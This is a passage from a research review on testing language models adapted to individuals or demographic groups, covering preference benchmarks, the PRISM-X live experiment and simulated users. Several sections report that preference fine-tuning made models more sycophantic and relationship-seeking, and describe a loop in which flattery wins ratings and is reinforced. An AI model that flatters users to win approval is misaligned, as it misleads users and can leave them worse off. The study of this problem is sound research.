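An evaluator can also adapt a reward model to a profile without further training by putting the profile in the model's prompt. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They built 288 profiles by combining 18 sets of values, drawn from real World Values Survey respondents, with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as concise or verbose and warm or cold. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of answers to 24 PRISM prompts, and the answers in each pair differed in values, style or both. With several versions of each pair, this gave 165,888 comparisons.

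Six models, including general language models and dedicated reward models, had to pick the answer that fitted each profile. Without a profile, accuracy was 42%. With the full profile, about 200 statements of values and four of style, the best model reached about 75%. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99%, although Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. The models could evidently apply a value once someone pointed it out, but they often failed to find it in a long description. This is a problem for any description of a group that lists everything known about the group's members.

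When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, all six models favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points and by 47 points for one of the reward models. The bias remained when the profile contained only four statements of each kind, so the length of the list of values can't explain it. If a profile mentions both religion and a liking for short answers, a reward model may improve its accuracy mainly by picking short answers.

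Unlike the other tests in this group, EVALUESTEER uses answers that no survey respondent saw. The correct choice follows from the coded profile, on the assumption that people prefer answers that agree with their values. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences depend on context and don't always match people's stated values. Their results measure whether a model can follow a description, which is necessary but not sufficient for serving the group described.

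### Averages over comparisons and over groups

A model that hasn't been adapted to any group can still serve some groups better than others, and a pooled average may not show this. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a micro average of preference margins, which weights every comparison equally, and a macro average, which weights every group equally.

Suppose one group made 900 comparisons and another made 100, and a model's average margins for them are 0.50 and 0.10. The micro average is 0.46 and the macro average is 0.30. If further training changes the margins to 0.52 and 0.05, the micro average rises to 0.473, but the macro average falls to 0.285. Imai and colleagues broke down the results of ordinary direct preference optimization by education and found that the smaller groups in both PRISM and Community Alignment tended to have below-average margins.

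MixDPO, the method Imai and colleagues propose, is still a pooled model that receives no group labels. Direct preference optimization normally uses a single number to set how strongly a difference between two answers affects the choice between them. MixDPO learns a distribution of such numbers, so it can treat some judgements as weak and others as strong. On PRISM, Imai and colleagues report higher macro averages and gains in the groups they examined, including those defined by age, gender, employment and education.

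These gains suggest that better pooled training can help many groups at once, and they raise the baseline that adapted models must beat. However, a margin can grow on pairs the model already ranked correctly. If every margin doubled, the averages would double without changing any ranking, so accuracy for each group would be a clearer measure.

The size of the overall improvement is also uncertain. In the main results, which use the small model Pythia-2.8B, MixDPO raised the win rate on PRISM from 51.1% to 62.3%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. In a fuller set of results for the same model and settings, the rate rose from 58.7% to 64.0%, about half as much. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the same version of MixDPO did much worse than ordinary training (58.2% against 69.3%).

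### Whose feedback, and how researchers process it

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of whose feedback goes into training with the effect of technical choices. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and everyone rated answers from the same pool of 1,761, so differences between the groups' ratings can't be due to the groups asking about different topics.

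The groups rated differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had about 27% higher odds than liberals. Agreement within each group was low. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

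Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the new answers. In separate experiments, they varied the rating scale, the way they handled disagreement and the training method. The table gives the size of the difference between the two options in each comparison, on the scorer's scale.

| Comparison | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
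|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's feedback | 0.035 | – |
| Liberals' or conservatives' feedback | – | 0.049 |
| White or Black participants' feedback | – | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | – |
| All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 | – |
| All ratings or unanimous ratings only | 0.203 | – |
| Direct preference optimization or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. (The "group" in its full name, group relative policy optimization, is a group of answers.)

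For toxicity, every technical choice mattered more than whether the feedback came from women or men. Keeping all the ratings instead of taking a majority vote had more than twice the effect of the raters' gender. For emotional awareness, however, the choice of group mattered almost as much as the choice of training method. Evaluators who compare models for two groups should therefore keep the rest of the process identical. Otherwise, they could easily mistake a difference in rating scales for a difference in values.

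Some of the technical effects may come from differences in the amount of data. The participants gave 5,475 ratings for toxicity, but a majority vote leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 answers. Participants disagreed on about 85% of answers, so unanimous ratings cover only a small part of the data. Reducing the scale to two points also removes the neutral ratings. The results support keeping disagreement in the data, but they don't establish how much of the benefit comes from the disagreement itself.

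The experiment also shows that a group's feedback changes a model, but not that the change suits the group. The models trained on women's feedback wrote answers that GPT-4o-mini scored as less toxic. Ali and colleagues call this an improvement, but men might prefer the answers of the models trained on men's feedback. The team compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of two experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but the experts did not represent any of the groups. A fuller test would have women and men each judge both kinds of model. If both groups preferred the models trained on women's feedback, there would be no reason to give men a different one.

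### Mixtures of models trained on real groups

None of these studies averages the parameters of models trained on different groups' feedback. A limited search found no study that does this and then tests the averaged model on held-out judgements from the same groups. Such a study may exist, but the main claim for using interpolated models to serve groups seems to lack a direct test.

The closest match is in speech recognition. *InterCorrect* (2026) fine-tunes a speech model separately on subgroups defined by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic background and first language, then merges the results into one model. The merging methods include plain averaging and techniques that first remove small or conflicting parameter changes. This shows that models trained on real demographic groups can be merged. But a merged speech model can help everyone because speakers with different accents all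 want an accurate transcript, while groups with different preferences may want incompatible answers.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, combine groups without merging parameters. They have a language model write several perspectives from within each demographic group, then combine these to estimate a population's opinions. On the GlobalOpinionQA and VITAL benchmarks, this reduced the distance between the estimates and people's answers by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with an earlier method. Giving every group equal weight worked best overall, partly because unequal weighting gave more weight to groups with larger errors. If the same happened with merged models, population shares would be a poor choice of mixing weights.

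There is a good statistical reason to run the missing test. Suppose the ideal value of some parameter differs by 1 between a small group and a large one. The small group's model has little data, so its estimate of its own ideal has an expected squared error of 4, while the large group's model has an error of 1. If the errors are independent and a mixture puts weight λ on the large group's model, its expected squared error for the small group is

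4(1 − λ)² + λ²(1 + d²)

where d is the difference between the two ideals. With d = 1, the small group's own model has an error of 4, and the best mixture, at λ = 2/3, has an error of 1.33. A small group could therefore be better off with a mixture than with a model trained only on its own feedback.

A pooled model can give much of the same benefit. The large group has four times as much data in this example, so pooling amounts to setting λ at 0.8, which gives an error of 1.44. If the ideals are further apart, with d = 3, the best mixture has an error of 2.86, but pooling has one of 6.56, worse than the small group's own model. Interpolation should therefore help most when a group is small and differs a lot from the rest. A direct test would score the pooled model, each group's own model and several mixtures on judgements from people who took no part in training. It would also have to choose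 the mixing weights on separate data, since the best of many mixtures will look good partly by luck.

### Ranking old answers and writing new ones

A model that ranks the recorded answers correctly may still write bad ones. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, and training can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers by making both less likely. If the preferred answer becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely, the margin in natural-log probability grows by 4.6. The model then does better on the test, but it is less likely to write the answer people preferred and more likely to write others that nobody in the dataset has judged.

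Berant and colleagues found that reward models can also become unreliable on the unfamiliar answers that training produces. Oh and colleagues present their country reward models as components for reinforcement learning but tested only the rankings. EVALUESTEER also tests choices between fixed answers, a limit that Ghate and colleagues acknowledge.

Accuracy also counts trivial and serious errors equally. A Chilean participant in PRISM asked why they should not cheat in their final exams and rated two answers 94 and 93. Ranking those answers in the wrong order lowers a model's accuracy as much as reversing a pair rated 100 and 1. Evaluators could report accuracy separately for pairs whose ratings differ widely, where a mistake is more likely to matter to the person.

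Studies that evaluate new answers, such as those on CuMA and MixDPO, use a language model as the judge instead of members of the group. The recorded judgements of real members cover only old answers, so finding out how members judge new ones requires a new experiment with people.

### When a group label stands for a topic or a style

An adapted model can predict a group's choices for reasons that have little to do with the group's values. For example, groups ask about different topics, which can make identical tastes look different in training as well as in win rates. Suppose people everywhere prefer neutral answers in 80% of pairs about war and opinionated answers in 80% of pairs about films. In one country, 90% of conversations are about war, and in another, 90% are about films. A reward model that ignores topic and is trained in the first country learns to favour neutral answers. It is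 right 74% of the time there (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%) but only 26% of the time in the second country. A pooled model that used the topic would be right 80% of the time in both, without a country label.

Splitting the data by person does not solve this problem, because new members of a group may ask about the same topics as the others. Researchers can again address it by using shared material, as Ali and colleagues did, or by making comparisons within a topic. With PRISM, they can also randomly assign people to invented countries and repeat the training. If models trained on the invented countries improve as much as those trained on the real ones, the gain comes from extra training rather than nationality.

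Style is harder to separate from substance. Oh and colleagues found that the preferences their method emphasised often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation, which they interpret as cultural differences in communication. They may be right, and people who get the tone they like are better served. But a model can learn to write more warmly for Mexicans without learning what they want from an answer on abortion or religion. Comparing answers of similar length and tone would show whether the model has learned anything beyond style.

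## Experiments in which people judge models trained on their own feedback

*PRISM-X* collected new judgements, which offline tests lack. In September 2025, 530 of the people who had rated answers for PRISM in 2023 returned to talk to models trained on those ratings. The participants were born in 52 countries and live in 32. They were paid £12 an hour for a session that took 52 minutes on average.

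### Four models, judged blind

Each participant compared four models:

- The generic model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as released.
- The pooled model is the same model after direct preference optimization on the ratings of all PRISM's participants.
- The conditioned model learned from the same ratings but also receives a learned code for the participant.
- The prompted model has no extra training, but its prompt describes the participant. Half the participants got a description of their demographics, such as age, gender and employment. The other half got a fuller profile, with their own written preferences and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices. The model was either the 8-billion-parameter version or one with 70 billion, also at random.

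Three of the four rounds repeated PRISM's conversation types, and the fourth covered a new one, emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote an opening message, saw all four models' answers side by side and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models appeared in random positions under letters that changed each round, so participants did not know which model was which.

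### A code built from shared components

The learned code sits in front of the prompt and takes up as much room as ten tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a model reads. Each position holds thousands of numbers, and PRISM has only about six conversations per person, far too few to learn so many numbers for everyone separately. The model therefore builds every code from ten shared components:

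eᵢ = wᵢ₁V₁ + wᵢ₂V₂ + … + wᵢ₁₀V₁₀

The components V₁ to V₁₀ are the same for everyone, but each person i has their own ten weights w. Training adjusts the components, the weights and the language model together. If one component came to favour blunt answers and another warm ones, a person's weights would set the balance between them. However, the components have no labels and need not match qualities that people would recognise.

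Half of the training objective uses each person's own code. The other half uses a generic code, which the model would also use for strangers, so the model learns common preferences alongside individual ones.

The ratings behind the codes were nearly two years old. The participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how a model should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. This is reassuring because the share who used language models daily had since risen from 5% to 32%.

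### What the participants preferred

The table compares each model with the generic one, except in the first column, where random choice would give every model 25%.

| Model | First choice after one answer | Odds of a first-place ranking | Rating (points) | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
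| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models beat the generic model on all four measures, and chance is very unlikely to explain this. The 95% interval for the conditioned model's lead in the ratings runs from 4.47 to 7.10 points. The fine-tuned models' advantage was about as large for emotional wellbeing as for the three kinds of conversation in the training data. The prices are weaker evidence, since nobody bought a subscription.

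The prompted model's poor result matters for groups because listing demographic attributes is the simplest way to tell a model which groups someone belongs to. The fuller profile did not clearly do better than the demographic one. However, this was a weak test of prompting because the researchers did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. The larger version also scored 6 points lower than the smaller one, which suggests that something other than the profile limited its performance.

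Participants also picked the answer that felt most personalised to them. The pooled model's odds of being picked were 1.51 times the generic model's, even though it had no information about the participant. The odds for the prompted model, which had a written profile of the participant, were 0.80 times the generic model's. In 79.4% of rounds, the answer that felt most personalised was also the participant's favourite. People seem to experience answers they like as personal, so asking users whether a model feels tailored to them is a poor test of whether it is.

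### The gap between the conditioned and pooled models

The conditioned model leads the generic model by 5.78 points. The pooled model, which receives no personal code, leads it by 4.33 points, or 75% as much. Only the small difference between the conditioned and pooled models, 1.45 points, could therefore support a claim that adapting to particular people helps.

In the next table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good, corrected for the number of comparisons.

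| Measure | Conditioned compared with pooled | p |
|---|---|---|
| First choice after one answer | Odds 1.12 times as high | 0.054 |
| First-place ranking | Odds 1.06 times as high | 0.31 |
| Rating | 1.46 points higher | 0.035 |
| Weekly price | $0.10 higher | 0.052 |

Only the rating difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. According to a statistical model of the full rankings, a participant would rank the conditioned model above the pooled one 51% of the time (interval 49% to 53%). The personal codes are therefore unlikely to provide a large average benefit, at least with this method and amount of data.

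The rating difference also depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had the most. An error on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for errors statistically. When the researchers deleted the affected data, the conditioned model's lead over the pooled one fell to 0.90 points without the affected conversations, 0.68 without the affected rounds, and 0.41 without any participant who saw an error. With margins of error of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points, none of these leads is distinguishable from zero. The lead in first choices is steadier, with odds still about 1.12 times as high after the researchers removed affected rounds.

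Even a reliable difference would not prove that the personal codes caused it. The two models had different training objectives, and the conditioned one might have been slightly better for everybody. A sharper test, which *PRISM-X* did not include, would keep the conditioned model and have each participant compare answers written with their own code, the generic code and a stranger's code. If people liked the answers written with a stranger's code as much as those written with their own, the adaptation would have no value.

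One explanation for the small gap is that most people want much the same improvements. The researchers saw no sign that training on people with contradictory wishes made the model worse for each of them, as they had thought it might. They also suggest that the pooled model may adapt without a code, because people reveal a lot about themselves through what they ask and how they ask it. If participants returned to their topics of 2023, the pooled model had already learned what they and people like them preferred there.

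A small average benefit could also hide large benefits for a few people. If a tenth of participants preferred the conditioned model 70% of the time and everyone else preferred it 49% of the time, the average would be about 51%. Four rounds per person are too few to identify those people.

### Longer answers and likeable traits

The researchers told every model to answer in about 50 words, but the fine-tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. At that rate, their 49 extra characters alone would give the fine-tuned models odds about 1.25 times the generic model's, which is a large part of their lead in first choices.

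The next table shows each model's results relative to the generic model before and after adjustment for length.

| Measure | Conditioned | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (odds) | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| First-place ranking (odds) | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Rating (points) | +5.78 → +3.26 | +4.33 → +2.54 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

The conditioned model still leads the generic model on all three measures, and the researchers conclude that individual adaptation does more than lengthen answers. But the pooled model, which has no individual adaptation, also still leads the generic model in rankings and ratings. The two fine-tuned models are now level in the rankings, and the conditioned model's lead over the pooled one halves to 0.72 points in the ratings. Its lead is unchanged only in first choices, because the two models wrote opening answers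 of about the same length.

Statistical adjustment can't fully separate length from quality. If a longer answer wins because it contains a useful detail, the adjustment removes a real benefit. People also write more to a model they like, which lengthens the conversation. *FSPO* (2025), which tests another personalisation method on real users, controlled length in the experiment itself by prompting the baseline model to write about 250 words, the average length of the personalised answers. It also made sure that both answers in a pair presented the same number of views, since many users seem to prefer direct answers. But such a test can't reward a model for learning that someone likes short answers.

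Fine-tuning also changed the style of the answers. GPT-5.4 scored each model's side of the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Specificity means concrete content that fits the user's situation. Sycophancy here includes flattery, and relationship-seeking means acting as a friend, such as by claiming shared experiences. The last column is the change in a trait's score after fine-tuning, multiplied by that trait's association with ratings when the other traits and length are held constant.

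| Feature | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products add up to about 6 points. The two fine-tuned models were rated 6.9 points higher on average than the other two, so these four features could account for most of the difference. These are associations, and other qualities of the answers may explain them. Specificity contributes the most to the total, and most people would count it as a real improvement. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking contribute nearly a third, and they may not be good for the people who reward them.

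### Approval now and benefit later

People who rate a model right after a conversation can only judge it by what they have noticed so far. Someone who shows a model a weak business plan may enjoy being told that it is excellent and rate the answer highly. If the business fails months later, the rating won't reflect that harm. A model trained on such ratings learns to flatter, people rate the flattery highly again, and the next round of training strengthens it. The model can win every comparison and still leave its users worse off.

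Longer experiments show how far first impressions can mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model with different levels of relationship-seeking. They controlled the level by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

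In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. The relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, while people felt less understood by the model. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological and social health.

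*PRISM-X* recorded judgements much like those of the first session, because its participants sent each model about three messages per round and did not keep any model beyond that round. If the appeal of its fine-tuned models faded in the same way, part of their lead would be temporary. But the fine-tuned models were only slightly more relationship-seeking than the others, and nobody has tested the effect of a difference that small over a month.

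Kirk and colleagues found no benefit in the longer experiment, but that doesn't prove harm either, and people may reasonably enjoy a friendly model for its own sake. An evaluator who overrules users' choices to protect their interests needs evidence about those interests. Evaluators could get some by repeating the ratings after several weeks, or by measuring results that users care about, such as whether advice worked.

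The same experiment also varied personalisation by giving only some participants a model with access to their earlier conversations. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model. Access to past conversations is a different method from a learned code, but the result also suggests that information about a person doesn't automatically improve the answers that person gets.

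### Results for groups

*PRISM-X* adapts its models to individuals, and its appendices don't report results by demographic group. They describe the participants by age, gender, ethnicity, religion and country, but break down the preferences only by model, type of conversation and kind of prompt. The average could therefore hide a group for whom the conditioned model worked much better or worse than the pooled one.

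The data are public and linked to the original PRISM profiles, so other researchers could look for such groups, but they could detect only large effects. With four comparisons per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the margin of error on a preference rate would be about 3 points for the 336 White participants, 8 points for the 50 Black participants, 10 points for the 32 people born in Chile, and 28 points for the four Indigenous participants. A preference rate of 51%, like the overall one, would be indistinguishable from 50% in every group.

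The learned codes also allow a more direct test. Researchers could average each of the ten weights across all the Chilean participants, give the model this Chilean code, and ask other Chileans to compare its responses with those it gives with the generic code.

Participants also rated six sources of information for personalisation on usefulness, comfort and control. Averaged over all three, instructions that people write themselves scored 76 out of 100, ratings of answers 73 and demographics 61. People thus find it more acceptable for a model to adapt to their instructions and ratings than to their demographic group, though demographics still scored well above psychological characteristics (50) and facial expressions or eye movements (36).

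### Other live tests of personal adaptation

Some smaller experiments report larger gains from personalisation, but they do not include the pooled model for comparison. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each chose between two answers to 30 prompts. The system learned each volunteer's preferences from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer, who did not know the task had changed. Volunteers chose the adapted answer 67% of the time, with an interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

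Learning anything useful from 15 choices is impressive, but some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone would like. If volunteers had also judged answers adapted to someone else, we would know whether it did.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) raises the same doubt. Its participants preferred the personalised assistant's response to a non-personalised one in 62% of comparisons. They also tended to prefer responses that left them in control, for example by asking before acting. If most people want an assistant to ask first, developers can train one model to do so for everyone.

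### Members of a group as judges

The clearest success for a group concerns language. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) adapted Llama models to Basque in many ways and invited any Basque speaker to compare the models' answers. Over 14 days, about 1,680 people wrote their own prompts and gave 12,890 judgements, with separate verdicts on content and language.

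Training on ordinary Basque text raised a model's score by more than 300 points when the model had no other Basque material. If the scores follow the chess rating scale, as is common, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons. The largest adapted model, with 70 billion parameters, was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This effect is far larger than anything in *PRISM-X*, probably because the original model's Basque was poor and Basque speakers all want correct Basque, even though they may disagree about politics or tone. Most participants had a degree and spoke Basque at a high or native level, so the results are weaker evidence about learners and people with less education. Prizes for activity attracted some dishonest users, whom Sainz and colleagues identified and banned. The models had not learned from Basque speakers' judgements, but the team later released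 the judgements collected in this test so that others could train on them.

It is less certain that people want a model to sound like their group. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) tested whether people rely more on an agent that uses their own variety of English. Speakers of African American English relied slightly more (0.12 standard deviations) on the agent that used Standard American English, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Speakers of queer slang showed no statistically significant difference. Reliance isn't the same as liking, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model serves people better by imitating them. People may want a model to understand their way of speaking without adopting it.

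*Mod-Guide* (2026) asked members of religious and ethnic minorities to compare feedback from five differently prompted versions of a tool that gives feedback on insensitive speech about such communities. The researchers tested whether the version people found most useful depended on their background. Bengali Hindus counted as a minority in the analysis of religion but as part of the majority in the analysis of ethnicity. A single label such as "minority" would have hidden this difference, and the same person may want different things from a model depending on whether a conversation concerns their religion or their ethnicity.

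A limited search found no live experiment in which members of demographic groups compared three models: one trained on their own group's feedback, one trained on another group's feedback, and one trained on pooled feedback. All three are necessary because the case for separate models requires each group to prefer its own model to both of the others.

Recruiting enough people for such an experiment is feasible. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) had 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States evaluate 28 models, with recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. None of the models was adapted to any of the groups. Even if each participant counts towards only one group, the groups average more than 1,000 members. With one comparison per member, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, which is enough to detect a 55%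 preference for a group's own model. Confirming a 51% preference would take nearly 10,000 independent comparisons per group.

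## Simulated users and raters told what to prefer

Live experiments are slow and expensive, so academic studies of personalisation usually rely on stand-ins for the people a model is meant to serve. Researchers use three kinds:

- A language model that applies a criterion, for example by picking the answer a child would find easier to understand.
- A language model that receives a person's profile and judges or converses as that person would. This is a simulated user.
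- A hired rater who applies a preference that the researchers have assigned, whatever the rater's own taste.

Raters given a criterion or an assigned preference judge whether an answer has a stated quality, while a language model given a profile guesses about the person described. No member of the group says what they want in any of these tests.

People can agree completely on the qualities of two answers and still disagree about which is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people all found answer A warmer and answer B more direct, and none of 21 language models disagreed. Yet four of the seven people preferred B overall, while 15 of the 21 language models preferred A. (Answer A also broke off before the end, which may have put some people off.)

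### Eight invented combinations of preferences

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an early study of interpolated models, used three pairs of opposite preferences. Answers could suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be concise or very informative, and be friendly or unfriendly. Taking one preference from each pair gives eight combinations, and each combination stood for a user.

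The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each of the six preferences, then averaged the parameters of the three models that matched a combination. They mainly compared this with a conditioned model that received the three preferences in its prompt and was trained on all eight combinations. Merging is easier to extend, since adding sassy and sarcastic styles required only two new models, even though it raised the number of combinations to 16.

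GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for training and judged the finished models on 50 prompts. For each pair of answers, it chose the one that better fit each of the three preferences, and the answer chosen for more preferences won. Twenty-four crowdworkers judged a smaller set. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

| Method | GPT-4 (%) | Crowdworkers (%) |
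|---|---|---|
| Merged models | 55.23 | 55.29 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| One model trained to imitate preferred answers | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Preferences in the prompt, no extra training | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Ordinary preference fine-tuning | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Starting model | 44.04 | 42.36 |

GPT-4 ranked the merged models first, but the crowdworkers ranked the prompt-conditioned model first. In direct comparisons between these two methods, the merged models won 174 of the 328 that GPT-4 decided (53%) and 67 of the 153 that the crowdworkers decided (44%). Even if every comparison were independent, the margins of error would be about 5 and 8 points, so neither judge clearly preferred one method. The 9-point gap between the judges is also just within its margin of error. The real margins are wider because the same prompts recur in every combination.

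The reversal therefore doesn't establish that people prefer the prompt-conditioned model, but it does show that GPT-4's judgment couldn't be relied on to rank two closely matched methods, even when the question was only which answer fitted a stated preference. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed where the differences were larger, and ranked both methods above the starting model and ordinary preference fine-tuning.

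The human averages are uncertain because some of them do not match the wins and losses in Jang and colleagues' appendix. Those counts give averages of 57.2% for the prompt-conditioned model and 54.2% for the merged models, but the model trained to imitate preferred answers averages 57.5%, about level with the prompt-conditioned model.

Neither ranking is evidence about a real group. Half of the simulated users want unfriendly answers, which few real people would choose, and the average counts all eight combinations of preferences equally. Crowdworkers who liked friendly answers had to favour unfriendly ones when assigned that preference. When GPT-4 judged the answers' general quality, ordinary preference fine-tuning did best, so a model can follow its instructions more closely and still give worse answers overall.

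Raters may also find it hard to judge on someone else's behalf. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed with each other on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40% for prompts personalised to a user. The personalised sample was very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The language models that judged the same sample agreed every time, but the researchers had picked cases where they expected high consensus.

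### A simulated twin for each participant

*PRISM-X* could check simulated users against the people they imitated because it repeated its live experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographics, their instructions for how a model should behave and their description of their values. In one version, it read the participant's conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

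Model strengths estimated from the simulated rankings correlated closely with those estimated from the human rankings, at 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. With only four models, though, a simulator can get a high correlation just by ranking the two fine-tuned models above the two weaker ones. The comparison between the pooled and conditioned models is the one that tests whether adapting to individuals helps. People slightly preferred the conditioned model, but GPT-4o, given the real conversations, ranked the pooled model higher.

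GPT-4o did much worse at predicting individuals. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Four models form six pairs, so rankings that agree on five of them have a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and random ones average 0.

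| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | about 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |

The last row measures people's self-consistency by comparing how participants ranked the models with the order implied by their ratings in the same round. This is a demanding standard because people would probably be less consistent if they repeated the task weeks later, but the gap is still large.

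A simulator can match the aggregate result while predicting individual preferences little better than a coin flip. Suppose 55% of people prefer model A to model B. A simulator that picks A for a random 55% of them reproduces the overall result, but its choice matches a given person's preference only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). It would also show about 55% preferring A in every group, including one in which most people prefer B.

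### Position, topics and agreeable users

The order of the answers affected GPT-4o far more than it affected people. The order was random, so without position bias each position would have held the top-ranked model about 25% of the time. For people, the shares ranged from 23.2% to 28.6%. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2% of the time. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring any model on average, but it can't correct the individual judgements that the bias has distorted.

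Newer judges can have the same fault. The judge in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), gpt-6-luna, favoured the first answer by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds. With two otherwise evenly matched answers, it would pick the first roughly 56% to 62% of the time.

Simulated users also talked about different topics than real participants did. The topics GPT-4o generated tended to be familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the real participants raised abortion, immigration to the UK, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and events too recent for GPT-4o's training data. The simulated users also resembled one another much more than the real ones did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. A model could therefore do well with simulated users and still handle badly the subjects that matter most to a particular group.

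An automatic grader scored the users' own messages from 1 to 10:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with and praising the model | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the model as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

These habits change how the tested models behave. The four models gave more opinionated, more specific and more sycophantic answers to simulated users than to people. When a real user became more agreeable, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next message, whereas with simulated users it tended to become less sycophantic. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss a feedback loop in which real users and the model increasingly flatter each other.

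The researchers used a simple prompt and a model that is now old, and they do not claim that their results are the best simulation can achieve. But many studies of personalisation have used much the same method.

### Profiles that move a judge away from the group

Simulating a group reduces one difficulty of simulating a person, because individual quirks average out. But stereotypes push every simulated member of the group in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove them.

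Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, give two reasons to expect language models to misrepresent identity groups. Most text does not state its author's identity, so passages that mention an identity are often written by people outside that group. Training also rewards the most likely text, which favours typical opinions over unusual ones. They compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants wrote as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

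When asked about life in American society, all four models portrayed non-binary people and people with impaired vision more like outsiders did than like members of those groups did, on most measures. GPT-4, writing as someone with impaired vision, related its views on immigration to being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Making the sampling more random did not solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Using a typical name instead of a group label often made portrayals of Black men and women more like their own accounts.

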